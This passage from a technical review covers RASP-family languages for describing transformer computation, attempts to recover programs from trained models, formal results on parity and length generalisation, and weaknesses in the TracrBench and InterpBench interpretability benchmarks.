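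The successes also come from tiny models that each do one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program but might contain short programs for particular tasks, a possibility they leave to future work.

### Python code for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked directly with pretrained language models but had a narrower goal. They asked a language model to write Python functions that predict which tokens each attention head attends to. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

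For each head, they recorded its attention patterns on simple children's stories and put the strongest weights into a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. The function could use standard language-processing tools, for example to find the grammatical parts of a sentence. After seeing the function's best and worst results, Claude could revise it once. The whole collection cost about $150.

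Hayes and colleagues measured the fit between the real weights $A$ and the predicted weights $\hat{A}$ by their overlap:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head splits its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two words and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Each head was compared with every program written for its model, and the best match was kept. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. An appendix lists lower averages for two of these models, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, in which every position can attend to every other, was the hardest to fit.

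In GPT-2, 96% of heads matched a program Claude had written for another head better than the one it had written for them, and in TinyLlama nearly all did. TinyLlama's heads had an average overlap of only 28% with their own programs. Claude was therefore poor at identifying what a particular head does, but its programs were varied enough to include a reasonable match for most heads.

#### Replacing heads with code

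Overlap shows only that two patterns look alike, so Hayes and colleagues also ran the language models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, replacing the best-matched heads first. On the same kind of stories as the prompts, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss of accuracy.

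The choice of program mattered. When Hayes and colleagues used random programs from the wrong category for a quarter of TinyLlama's heads, the model scored 25.5% on a four-option science quiz, about what guessing would give. But a wrong pattern can hurt performance by feeding misleading information into later layers, even if the model didn't need the original head. Earlier studies had found that many heads can be removed altogether, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that some of their models improved after light replacement for a similar reason. Replacing an unimportant head is therefore a weak test of a program.

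Many of the programs are also very simple. In GPT-2, a large share of heads attend mostly to the first token. That position receives no information from later tokens, so a head that attends only to it gets no information about the rest of the sentence.

#### What the code leaves out

Each program describes where a head attends, but the original weights still determine what the head copies from there. The programs don't explain the feed-forward layers either. Hayes and colleagues fitted every head separately, so their code doesn't show how one head uses the output of another. For an induction circuit, the code could describe both heads' attention patterns without showing that the second head's pattern depends on what the first head stored.

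The code may also compute the right pattern differently from the model. A Python function can call a grammar parser to find the subject of a verb, whereas the model has to compute this in its earlier layers. Even a perfect match would leave that computation unexplained. D-RASP programs, unlike these functions, cover the whole path from input to output, so they can serve as candidate algorithms for a complete model.

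### Written weights and trained weights

Newer language models can sometimes recover a complete program from weights, but the best results come from networks that another language model wrote. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied small feed-forward networks that play simple video games. These networks allow a comparison between constructed and trained weights, though they are not transformers.

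OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network for the game Breakout by listing its 20,486 weights directly, only 815 of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

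Astra did much worse on networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained on three new games. It usually identified where objects appeared on the board, which a person can also see by plotting the first layer's weights, but it mostly missed the rules. For a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in each of three attempts, but incorrectly described stepping on a mole as enough to hit it. The player must also choose the "do nothing" action while standing there.

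The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra had to read the trained networks without tools. Still, Astra could recover an exact program from a sparse, constructed network without being able to explain a trained one.

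## Which computations RASP and its dialects can express

A library made from RASP programs has the same limits as RASP. A single RASP step can hide a whole algorithm, and transformers rarely learn some of these steps. RASP also cannot describe several mechanisms that researchers have found in trained models. Later dialects restrict RASP, make it more detailed, or add loops.

### When one step hides the algorithm

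RASP accepts any element-wise function, so a program can do nearly all its computation in one lookup table, as TracrBench's prime test does. Someone who found the complete circuit would locate the table without learning anything about how to test for primes.

Parity is a less obvious case. The task is to decide whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. A RASP program counts the 1s and takes the remainder after dividing by two:

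```
ones   = selector_width(select(tokens, 1, ==))
parity = ones % 2
```

For [1, 0, 1, 1], every position counts three 1s and outputs 1, meaning odd. The first line uses attention in the ordinary way. The second line becomes a lookup table. For lists of up to ten elements, the table needs 11 entries, which alternate between 0 and 1, and it doesn't cover a list with eleven 1s.

Trained transformers rarely learn parity in a way that works on longer inputs, although such a short program suggests it should be easy for them. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found that their models did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

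### What RASP-L forbids

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict which tasks a transformer would learn to do on inputs of any length. They considered RASP too expressive for this, because it can express programs that a transformer can represent but is unlikely to learn. Their dialect, RASP-L (for "learnable"), has two main restrictions.

The first limit is that every variable must be an 8-bit integer, which has only 256 possible values. Parity needs a sum that grows with the input, and Zhou and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a model to add correctly beyond the totals in its training data. The limit doesn't rule out every hidden algorithm, since a table of small primes would still fit.

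The second restriction is that a program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. A transformer can represent halving, but position vectors that support it for 20 tokens may not work for 50. RASP-L also adds one feature, which lets `aggregate` take a minimum or maximum as well as an average.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training lengths. Their results fit this conjecture. Transformers generalised on counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying lists without repeats, but not on parity, addition, or copying lists with repeats.

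They then changed the format of two failed tasks so that short programs could solve them. For addition, they reversed the digits of the answer, so that each carry depended on the digit just written, and added markers to show which digits belong together. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chains of carries. For parity, they had the model write the running answer after each 1. Most models trained on inputs longer than 35 then gave perfect answers at length 50.

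These successes are good evidence for the conjecture because Zhou and colleagues used it to choose the new formats. The failures are weaker evidence. As *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* points out, RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

### Why C-RASP cannot express parity

C-RASP, the counting dialect, has a complete definition. Its programs can add, subtract and compare counts, but cannot take a remainder. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what GPT-style transformers with softmax attention can do.

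*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that no C-RASP program computes parity. The proof begins with strings made only of the letter "a", for which parity just means whether the length is even. On these strings, every true/false rule eventually stops changing:

1. A rule that checks the current letter gives the same answer everywhere.
2. Suppose that all the conditions inside a program's counts have settled by position $n$. After that, each count either rises by 1 at every position or stays the same.
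3. Any sum or difference of these counts therefore changes by a fixed amount $c$ per position. If its value at position $n$ is $s$, its value at a later position $i$ is $s + c(i-n)$.
4. A quantity that changes at a constant rate crosses a threshold at most once, so a comparison that uses it also settles.

The same argument applies to counts nested inside other counts, one level at a time. The correct answer for parity never becomes constant, because it flips with every new "a".

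An extended version of C-RASP can also check whether a position is a multiple of a fixed number, such as 2, and can look back a fixed distance. It can recognise strings of a's with even length, but still cannot compute parity when the string contains other letters. The proof uses strings in which every "a" is surrounded by so many b's that the program cannot look from one "a" to the next. The a's are also spaced so that every position check gives the same result at each of them. The extra operations then provide no useful information, and the first argument applies again.

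### Hard, uniform and graded attention

Dialects also differ in how attention combines positions. Hard attention reads a single position. Uniform attention gives equal weight to every selected position, as RASP's true/false selectors do. The softmax attention in real transformers can also give some positions more weight than others.

B-RASP, short for Boolean RASP, handles only true/false values and corresponds to transformers with hard attention. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, a class of string patterns that require neither unlimited counting nor remainders. C-RASP's counting corresponds to uniform attention. Neither dialect includes the other:

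| Question about a string | B-RASP | C-RASP | RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have more a's than b's? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignoring e's, is the last letter a "b"? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the number of a's even? | No | No | Yes |

A transformer with hard attention can answer the second question by attending only to the latest letter that isn't an "e". C-RASP can count the b's and the e's but cannot pick out that letter. RASP can, by numbering the letters other than "e" and selecting the one with the highest number so far. Trained transformers also have trouble with this task, although softmax attention can approximate hard attention.

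Huang and colleagues gave D-RASP, the dialect they used for decompilation, full softmax attention, but they proved that one part of D-RASP can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Programs in this part do not use positions, and they round the results of `aggregate` and element-wise operations to a fixed number of bits. The numbers in their `select` and `project` operations must be logarithms of positive fractions, or minus infinity.

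An example shows why graded attention adds so little here. Softmax turns a score of log 2 into a weight of 2, before it scales the weights to add up to one, and a score of 0 into a weight of 1. Suppose that a string has $A$ a's with weight 2 and $B$ b's with weight 1. The share of attention on the a's is

$$\frac{2A}{2A+B},$$

which is more than a half exactly when $2A > B$. C-RASP can check this by adding the count of a's to itself. Minus infinity gives a weight of zero, which leaves a position out. Rounding leaves only a limited number of possible results, which comparisons of this kind can tell apart.

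Rounding also makes parity impossible to express. The share of 1s in a list might be 500/1,000 or 501/1,000, and with few enough bits both round to the same number. RASP's parity program works at every length only because RASP keeps numbers exact.

Some trained models use graded attention. In two bracket-matching models that Huang and colleagues decompiled, one for brackets nested at most 2 deep and one for at most 12, attention gave different weights to opening and closing brackets. D-RASP can express this weighting directly. C-RASP can reproduce its effect by multiplying counts, but the program doesn't show that a single head did the weighting.

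| Dialect | Attention | Numbers | Loops | Route to transformer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | Uniform, over any true/false selection | Any | No | Tracr, for part of the language |
| RASP-L | Uniform, plus minimum and maximum | 8-bit integers, with little arithmetic on positions | Only by generating tokens one at a time | No compiler of its own |
| C-RASP | Uniform, as counting | Whole-number counts | No | A published translation into softmax transformers |
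| B-RASP | Hard | True/false values only | No | A proof of equivalence to hard-attention transformers |
| D-RASP | Graded softmax | Real numbers | No | Goes the other way, from weights to programs |
| ALTA | Uniform, over positions with matching values | Limited integers, sets of them, and real numbers sorted into ranges | Yes | Its own compiler |

### Writing closer to the weights: TLang

Softmax alone does not capture everything researchers have found in trained models. Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* proposes TLang, a notation developed at Brown University for specifying individual attention heads and neurons. Its basic variable is a feature, a direction in the residual stream. A head has rules for where it reads and what it copies, and a neuron sums features and produces an output if the total passes a threshold. A compiler turns these descriptions into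 the weights of a transformer that uses rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding how far apart two tokens are.

This removes RASP's hiding place for algorithms, because a TLang author who wants a prime test has to build it neuron by neuron. It also gives finer control over attention. Part of Rousell's version of the indirect-object circuit is a head that detects repeated tokens. At each position, the head gives equal weight to the current token, any earlier copies of it and the start marker. It adds 3 to a feature called "duplicate" and subtracts 6 times the weight on the start marker:

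| Earlier copies of the token | Weight on the start marker | Value of "duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |

The start marker has the same role as in RASP's counting trick, but here the head produces a usable signal without a feed-forward layer. The signal is the difference between two larger contributions.

#### Many weak contributions

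Models often combine many components that each contribute a little. Rousell cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Rousell also cites a test of the induction circuit, the pair of heads that continues repeated sequences. The usual two-head explanation accounted for only 35% of the improvement in prediction that the induction head provided. To explain more, the researchers had to add two more heads and let the first head read the previous three tokens.

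Most of the dialects can express a sum of many terms. RASP can add the outputs of any number of heads, and D-RASP adds up the output scores from all its `project` operations. But a program written this way is nearly as long as a list of the model's parts. Programmers also have no reason to use fifty rough rules when one exact rule will do, so libraries are unlikely to contain models that combine many rough rules, even though the language allows them.

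#### Features that share directions

A RASP program cannot specify that two variables overlap, because RASP does not assign directions to variables. The compiler chooses the directions, and Tracr makes them all perpendicular. TLang also uses perpendicular directions by default, but programmers can choose overlapping ones.

It has a special type of feature for numbers. Rousell cites evidence that language models place some quantities along a curve in a few dimensions. One study found this in models that predict where a line of text will break. TLang represents a number $c$ by $k$ pairs of coordinates:

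$$\sqrt{\lambda_p}\,(\cos\theta_p c,\ \sin\theta_p c), \qquad p = 1, \dots, k.$$

The dot product of the vectors for two numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ is then

$$\sum_{p=1}^{k} \lambda_p \cos\big(\theta_p (c_1 - c_2)\big),$$

which depends only on the difference between them. With suitable values of $\lambda_p$, it is largest when the numbers are equal and falls as they move apart, so an attention head can look for a close match. In Rousell's example, 150 possible values take up only eight dimensions, whereas Tracr's categorical encoding would need 150.

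#### Backup heads

A RASP program can compute the same answer twice, but it describes only what happens when all its parts work normally. It therefore cannot specify backup attention heads like those in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers disable the name mover heads.

TLang could probably express a backup head. A later head could avoid any name already in the output feature, much as Rousell's name mover avoids names marked for suppression. This later head would have little effect while the first head worked, and would start copying if someone removed the first head. Rousell's version of the circuit has three heads and no backups, while the published circuit has 26 heads. Rousell acknowledges that TLang still needs better tools for computations spread over many components and for the noise that training leaves behind.

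### How ALTA adds loops

*ALTA* presents a language from Google DeepMind that adds loops, which RASP lacks. Every layer of the compiled model uses the same weights, so each pass through the layer is one iteration of the loop. The compiled model can be a Universal Transformer, which keeps applying its layer until a stopping condition holds.

One of ALTA's parity programs works from left to right. Each position starts with its own bit and a flag that shows whether it has finished. Only the first position starts as finished. In every layer, attention heads fetch the bit and the flag from the position to the left. If that neighbour has finished and the current position hasn't, the position combines the two bits (equal bits give 0, different bits give 1) and sets its own flag. For the input [1, 0, 1], this takes two layers:

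| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, finished | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1, finished | 1, finished | 1 |
| After two layers | 1, finished | 1, finished | 0, finished |

The last position outputs 0, which means the number of 1s is even. An input of length $N$ needs $N-1$ layers. The circuit contains a procedure for parity, whereas the RASP program's circuit looks up the answer.

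ALTA's compiler also avoids many of Tracr's huge lookup tables. It represents a feed-forward layer as a list of rules that each include only the relevant variables. Suppose a program has to check whether five letters from a 26-letter alphabet form one of 1,000 known words. A full table would have nearly 12 million entries, but ALTA needs only 1,000 rules.

Its developers used this to write a program for SCAN, a set of tasks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables can take more than $10^{60}$ combinations of values, but the compiled models need fewer than 2,000 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. Another program adds two whole numbers of any size in $N+2$ layers, where $N$ is the number of digits in the longer number. The compiled version made no errors on sample pairs with up to 50 digits.

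ALTA adds computation whose depth depends on the input, but its attention is still all-or-nothing. By default, a head can only select exact matches. To select every value below 3, a program has to store the set {0, 1, 2} and match against its members.

Trained language models usually get extra steps differently, by writing intermediate results as text and reading them back. The parity models of Zhou and colleagues did this by writing down the running answer. Each new token requires another pass through the transformer, so even a dialect without loops can describe one step of a longer procedure.

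In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) designed another language, PSL, whose programs are rules that act when certain conditions hold. They compile PSL into a modified transformer with all-or-nothing attention and prove that the language is Turing-universal, meaning that with unlimited time and memory it can express any computation a computer can perform.

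### Possible, writable and learnable

What C-RASP can express, what transformers can compute, and what training can find are separate limits, and parity shows that they can differ widely. A transformer might compute parity even though C-RASP provably cannot express it, and training might not find such a transformer even if one can be constructed.

#### What a transformer can compute

Some tasks are out of reach for every transformer. Running a transformer on $n$ tokens takes about $n^2$ steps, so, as Zhou and colleagues note, a single pass cannot solve a problem that needs $n^3$ steps, however large the model is. Parity is much easier than that, and several constructions solve it at any length. They differ in what has to grow with the input:

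- ALTA's left-to-right program needs more layers.
- A construction by Chiang and Cholak needs more numerical precision.
- The method of writing down running answers needs more tokens.

C-RASP describes transformers with fixed depth and limited precision that answer in a single pass, so its result on parity applies only to such transformers.

#### What training finds

The theory that links C-RASP to length generalisation assumes an ideal learner. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, the learner picks a transformer that perfectly fits every input up to half the maximum length and is nearly the simplest such transformer by a particular measure. If C-RASP can express the task, the learner will get all inputs right up to the full length once the training inputs are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length.

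Training results have matched the theory well so far. The same paper tested 17 formal languages and found C-RASP programs, with the extra position operations, for 13 of them. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on these 13 and failed on the other four, for which the paper proves no such program exists. Other measures of a language's complexity predicted the results much less well.

A capped version of parity is harder for the theory to explain. The task is to accept a string if its number of a's is even and no higher than some cap. C-RASP can express this by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on). Transformers should therefore learn it eventually, but earlier experiments suggested that they fail even with fairly low caps.

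Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the program's size. They prove that in two restricted parts of C-RASP, a program for capped parity must grow in proportion to the cap. A program that checks for more than $k$ a's hardly grows with $k$, since it only has to store that number. They also prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's size. This limit is consistent with parity needing an enormous amount of data but doesn't prove that it does.

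They then trained four-layer transformers and tested them on strings two to three times as long as any in training. For the simple check for more than $k$ a's, accuracy never fell below 93.8%. For capped parity it was much lower:

| Highest allowed number of a's | Trained model | A rule that checks only the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.1% | about 98% |
| 16 | 84.2% | about 97% |
| 32 | 82.5% | about 94% |
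| 64 | 85.6% | about 87% |
| 128 | 74.2% | about 95% |

The last column is derived from Zetzsche and colleagues' description of their test strings. Half of the strings are correct, a quarter have too many a's, and a quarter have an odd number of a's. In long strings, most odd counts are also above the cap, so a rule that ignores parity makes few mistakes. The trained models did worse than this rule in every row, which confirms that they generalised badly but cannot show whether they lost track of parity, the cap or both. The row for 64 has another flaw, because the training strings had at most 50 characters and so none exceeded the cap.

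*ALTA* tests more directly whether training finds an algorithm that the architecture can run. It trains transformers on parity with inputs of up to 20 bits and tests them on inputs of 21 to 40 bits. Some of the models reused their weights in every layer and had enough layers, in theory, to learn the left-to-right method. All the models instead behaved like the two-step RASP program with a table that stops at the largest count seen in training. They handled some longer inputs, but not inputs with more 1s than they had seen before.

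The developers then trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce every intermediate step of a left-to-right program and compiled the rest of the weights. When the program identified its neighbour by relative position, the model also worked on the longer inputs. The architecture could therefore run the algorithm, and the feed-forward layers could learn their part of it, but training on inputs and answers alone had not produced it. Training seemed to produce the method that needed the fewest layers rather than the one with the fewest rules. The left-to-right program, reduced to what the training data required, had 7 rules, and the counting program had 31.

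#### The same task in a different format

Whether a dialect can express a task also depends on the format of the answer. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters or reverse the string. All three tasks have short RASP programs, and copying takes a single Map. But the models got nearly every answer wrong on strings even slightly longer than those in training. When copying or swapping, they usually wrote correct letters but stopped too early.

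This is weaker evidence against using RASP to predict what transformers learn than it looks, because the tasks differ slightly. A RASP program produces the whole output at once, so each position only has to copy its own letter. The trained models wrote one letter at a time, so they had to keep track of their place in the input and decide when to stop. C-RASP cannot express copying one letter at a time when strings can contain repeats. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that the information a C-RASP program can carry from the first half of an input to the second grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, while copying a random string exactly requires information about every letter.

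The training data also made the tasks harder. Each model was trained on strings from a narrow range of lengths, such as 31 to 40 letters, and Zhou and colleagues found that even on their easy counting task, models failed to generalise when all the training examples had the same length. For reversal, Zavoral and colleagues used one layer, although the RASP program needs two.

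## Which tasks the libraries contain

RASP can express far more than the libraries contain. More than two fifths of the tasks in TracrBench's printed list apply a fixed function to each element, such as doubling it or taking its cosine, so their programs need no attention. In InterpBench, the share is about three fifths.

### What each task needs

Thurnherr and Scheurer list their tasks in an appendix but do not group them. The counts below come from a new classification, which asks for the least information that a position needs to produce its output:

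- its own element, as in squaring every number;
- its index, with or without its own element, as in setting every third element to zero;
- something from another position, as in sorting. This includes the list's length, because a RASP program has to count positions to get it.

| Tasks | Total | Own element only | Index | Other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracrBench, printed list | 101 | 43 | 9 | 49 |
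| InterpBench, from TracrBench | 59 | 41 | 3 | 15 |
| InterpBench, main models by GPT-4 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| InterpBench, later models by GPT-4 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The rule sorts tasks by their descriptions, and a few descriptions are ambiguous. One TracrBench task "checks if the sequence consists of numbers divisible by" three, which could mean one answer for the whole sequence. Gupta and colleagues describe the same task as a check on each number, and the table follows their reading. The other reading would change the table's counts to 42, 9 and 50. The printed list has 101 entries and the library has 121 programs, so the list probably leaves out the 20 used as prompt examples.

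InterpBench includes 40 of the 43 single-element tasks on TracrBench's list, but only 15 of the 49 that need information from other positions. The missing programs were probably the ones that did not train well, in which case retraining removed most of the tasks in which attention matters.

Khan and colleagues found 120 feed-forward components and 43 attention heads in InterpBench's 84 RASP circuits, so at least 41 of the circuits contain no attention head. This is consistent with the classification, in which 56 circuits have none.

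### Many tasks, one circuit

Every single-element task has the same one-line program, `result = map(f, tokens)`, and differs only in the function `f`:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0 | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Factorial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 |

Tracr stores each of these rows as a lookup table in one feed-forward layer. The circuits differ only in the table's entries, since in each one the layer takes in the token and outputs the answer. InterpBench's models for these three functions also share an architecture, with two layers, four dimensions in the residual stream and 384 weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. Its model for the identity task, which returns its input unchanged, has the same architecture.

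When iarcuschin added ten models to InterpBench, each came with an answer key, a file listing the connections in its circuit. Seven of these files are identical byte for byte. They belong to the models for absolute value, Fibonacci numbers, rounding, sine, arcsine, and counting up or down to a multiple of three. A method that ignored the network and always returned this circuit would get a perfect score on all seven.

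A single-element task can still have a different circuit if its author wrote the program in several steps. For example, the model that clips each number to the range from 2 to 7 has a larger answer key, probably because its program applies the two limits one after the other.

The tasks that need other positions also include near-copies. TracrBench has three tasks that count how often each element occurs ("histogram", "count frequency" and "count occurrences") and two that compute the median. It has separate entries for counting larger elements, counting smaller ones and ranking, though a rank is little more than a count of smaller elements. The 49 tasks fall into about ten families, according to the steps that a natural RASP program would take:

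| Steps | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compare elements and count the matches | 7 | How many elements are smaller |
| Find the length and combine it with the position's own element | 4 | Multiply by the length |
| Fetch from a place that the index determines | 6 | Swap each pair of neighbours |
| Find the length, then fetch | 6 | Return the last element |
| Fetch one element and combine it with the position's own | 8 | Add the next element |
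| Fetch two elements and combine them | 4 | Average the first and last |
| Test every position, then check whether all or any pass | 7 | Palindrome |
| Rank the elements, then fetch by rank | 5 | Sort |
| Test the whole list, then reverse it if it passes | 1 | Reverse a sorted list |
| Combine every element in one formula | 1 | Evaluate a polynomial |

The 101 tasks have about 12 circuit shapes, by a rough estimate that counts single-element lookups as one family and tasks that use the index as another. Some programs need extra steps at the end of the list, where an element has no right-hand neighbour, and counting those variants separately might double the number.

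The 59 tasks that InterpBench took from TracrBench cover nine of the 12 families. None of them fetches one element and combines it with another, although that family is the largest of the ten whose tasks need information from other positions. Khan and colleagues mention sorting among the behaviours in InterpBench, but neither of InterpBench's printed task lists contains a sorting task.

Tan and colleagues counted 35 distinct circuits in InterpBench. Their count may be higher partly because Gupta and colleagues assigned each program's attention heads to random heads in the new network, so two models can use different heads for the same steps.

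### Why copies make a result look more certain

Suppose method A does better than method B on nine of the ten models in that upload, including all seven with identical keys. If the methods were equally good and the result on each model were an independent coin flip, an outcome at least this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time.

But if the seven copies always favour the same method, they count as only one coin flip. A's lead is then 3 to 1, and four fair flips give a result at least that lopsided 62.5% of the time, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which method is better on circuits in general.

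In practice, copies will not behave in exactly the same way, because they have different weights and lookup tables. A standard formula covers the cases in between. If a group has $m$ models and the results on any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth about

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, the 41 single-element tasks from TracrBench would be worth 41/21, or about two models. At 0.2 they would be worth between four and five. Adding more copies can never raise the number above $1/\rho$.

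Gupta and colleagues do not report such correlations, and their statistical tests treat the 16 main models as independent. Eight of these models appear to have one-component circuits, because each has a single value for the effect of ablating circuit components. If the results on those eight had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they would provide as much information as about 1.8 independent models, and the full set of 16 would provide as much as about 10. The published p-values would then overstate the evidence.

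Copies are still useful for measuring how much a method's score depends on randomness in training. When comparing methods, it would be safer to average the scores within each family first.

### Spam filters with twelve words

GPT-4 gave several of InterpBench's main tasks realistic names, such as detecting spam. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the input "Hi", "offer", "free" produces the output "not spam", "spam", "spam". The program classifies each word separately by checking it against a list of keywords. The uploaded settings show a vocabulary of 14 tokens. Probably 12 of these are words and the other two are special tokens for the start and for padding, since the identity model has 13 input tokens and only 11 outputs.

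The emoji sentiment task is even smaller. Its model has five input tokens, two of them special, and three outputs, so it maps three symbols to three labels.

In three other tasks, the model stores answers about the spelling of words instead of computing them. One task reverses each word, one alternates capital and small letters, and one gives the ratio of vowels to consonants. Each word is a single token, so the model has no access to its letters, and Python computed the answers during compilation. The reversal and capitalisation models each have ten input tokens and eight outputs, which is consistent with a table of eight words.

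The task that "creates a cascading effect" also uses the index, repeating each token more times the later it occurs. Its model has 27 possible outputs, which is consistent with three ordinary tokens and nine possible repeat counts.

The circuit labels are questionable even for the identity model. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of the model's circuit components one at a time, at least one component never affected the output. A discovery method that correctly left this component out would get a lower score. In a circuit this small, one doubtful label can change the score a lot.

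### Where the bias comes from

Thurnherr and Scheurer got most of their task ideas by asking language models for algorithms and choosing the suitable ones by hand. They took others from Michaud and colleagues' study of MIPS, a system that extracts programs from recurrent networks. Fourteen of the 43 single-element tasks are standard mathematical functions, such as square root, logarithm and hyperbolic sine. These functions are familiar and easy to write in Python, but they do not add new circuits. Some hardly make sense for lists of whole numbers, since rounding changes nothing and arcsine has a real value only for −1, 0 and 1.

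The output format also excluded some tasks and changed others. A RASP program returns one value for each input position, a rule the TracrBench prompt states several times. If a task has a single answer, the program has to repeat it at every position, so the polynomial task returns [43, 43, 43, 43]. Removing duplicates becomes replacing them with zeros, and inserting zeros between the elements pushes the second half of the list out of the output. The format excludes tasks whose answers are naturally longer than the input, such as explaining each step of a calculation.

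TracrBench limits inputs to ten elements, and most of InterpBench's models have ten positions. InterpBench includes two versions of the running-fraction task, which differ in length:

| Positions | Residual dimensions | Weights in attention and feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3,456 |
| 60 | 120 | 345,600 |

An input 12 times as long required 100 times as many weights. Most vocabularies are small, although the model that checks for Fibonacci numbers has a vocabulary of 102 input tokens. One version of the hand-coded indirect-object model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but its circuit did not come from a RASP program.

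Each RASP model also performs only one task, so none has to identify which task an input requires. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training models that contain many circuits.

TracrBench lost no tasks when GPT-4 failed on longer programs, because people wrote the missing programs. InterpBench, which includes 26 programs generated with GPT-4, had no step in which people filled such gaps. Those 26 programs have 25 different case numbers between 2 and 39, so 13 numbers in that range are unused. Some of the unused numbers may belong to programs that failed to compile or train, but Gupta and colleagues do not say so.

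### The tasks behind the trained programs

The studies that recovered programs from trained models had different aims, so they used different tasks. Friedman and colleagues used the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had chosen to demonstrate what RASP could do, all of which need information from other positions. Huang and colleagues took their algorithmic tasks and formal languages from earlier research on which tasks transformers can learn and extend to longer inputs.

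| | TracrBench | InterpBench's RASP models | Friedman and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 10 | Usually 10, up to 60 | 8 or 16 on the RASP tasks | 150 in tests |
| Output | One value per position | One value per position | One value per position on the RASP tasks | The next token, or all tokens that may come next |
| Sorting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching brackets | No | Only the difference between two running fractions | Yes | Yes |
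| Copying what followed an earlier match | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes the induction circuit. Its absence from the libraries is surprising, because researchers have found it in ordinary language models and both studies of trained programs recovered it. The task lists in these studies also have few simple lookups. Huang and colleagues' tasks include some formal languages in which the current symbol alone determines which symbols may come next.

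Only Friedman and colleagues included ordinary text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find names in news articles. This was possible because the rules were learned, so nobody had to write them.

### Adding what is missing

An induction circuit would be easy to add. In the notation of the earlier sections, it takes two lines:

```
prev   = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
result = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
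```

For the input 7, 2, 5, 7, the last position outputs 2. Avoiding Tracr's problems with averages and empty selections would require using GPT-style attention, letting each token appear at most twice, and scoring only the positions whose token has occurred before.

Factual recall would take more work. Friedman and colleagues mention finding and editing stored facts as a line of interpretability research, but no entry in either library tests it. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about where a person lives. A RASP program could do this in three steps:

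1. An attention head copies the first name to the position of the surname.
2. A feed-forward layer looks up the city for that pair of names.
3. Another head copies the city to the end of the sentence.

For 50 first names and 50 surnames, Tracr's table would need 2,500 hidden units, even if the model covered only 100 people. ALTA, which stores only the rules a program needs, could use about 100 units. To answer questions about a person's job as well, the model would need a second table or another variable that specifies the question.

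Such an entry would test whether a method can find where a network stores a fact. It would not reproduce how an ordinary model might spread facts across layers or store them in overlapping directions, because a RASP program specifies neither. Someone could retrain the network with too few dimensions to give every fact its own direction, but would then have to check that it still used the intended circuit.

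Multi-digit addition is also missing. RASP can express it for numbers of limited length, but a carry can depend on every column to its right, so the program has to find the nearest column that determines the carry. Generating an answer one token at a time would require a program that computes the next token and a procedure that runs the model repeatedly. Backup heads would require a lower-level language such as TLang.
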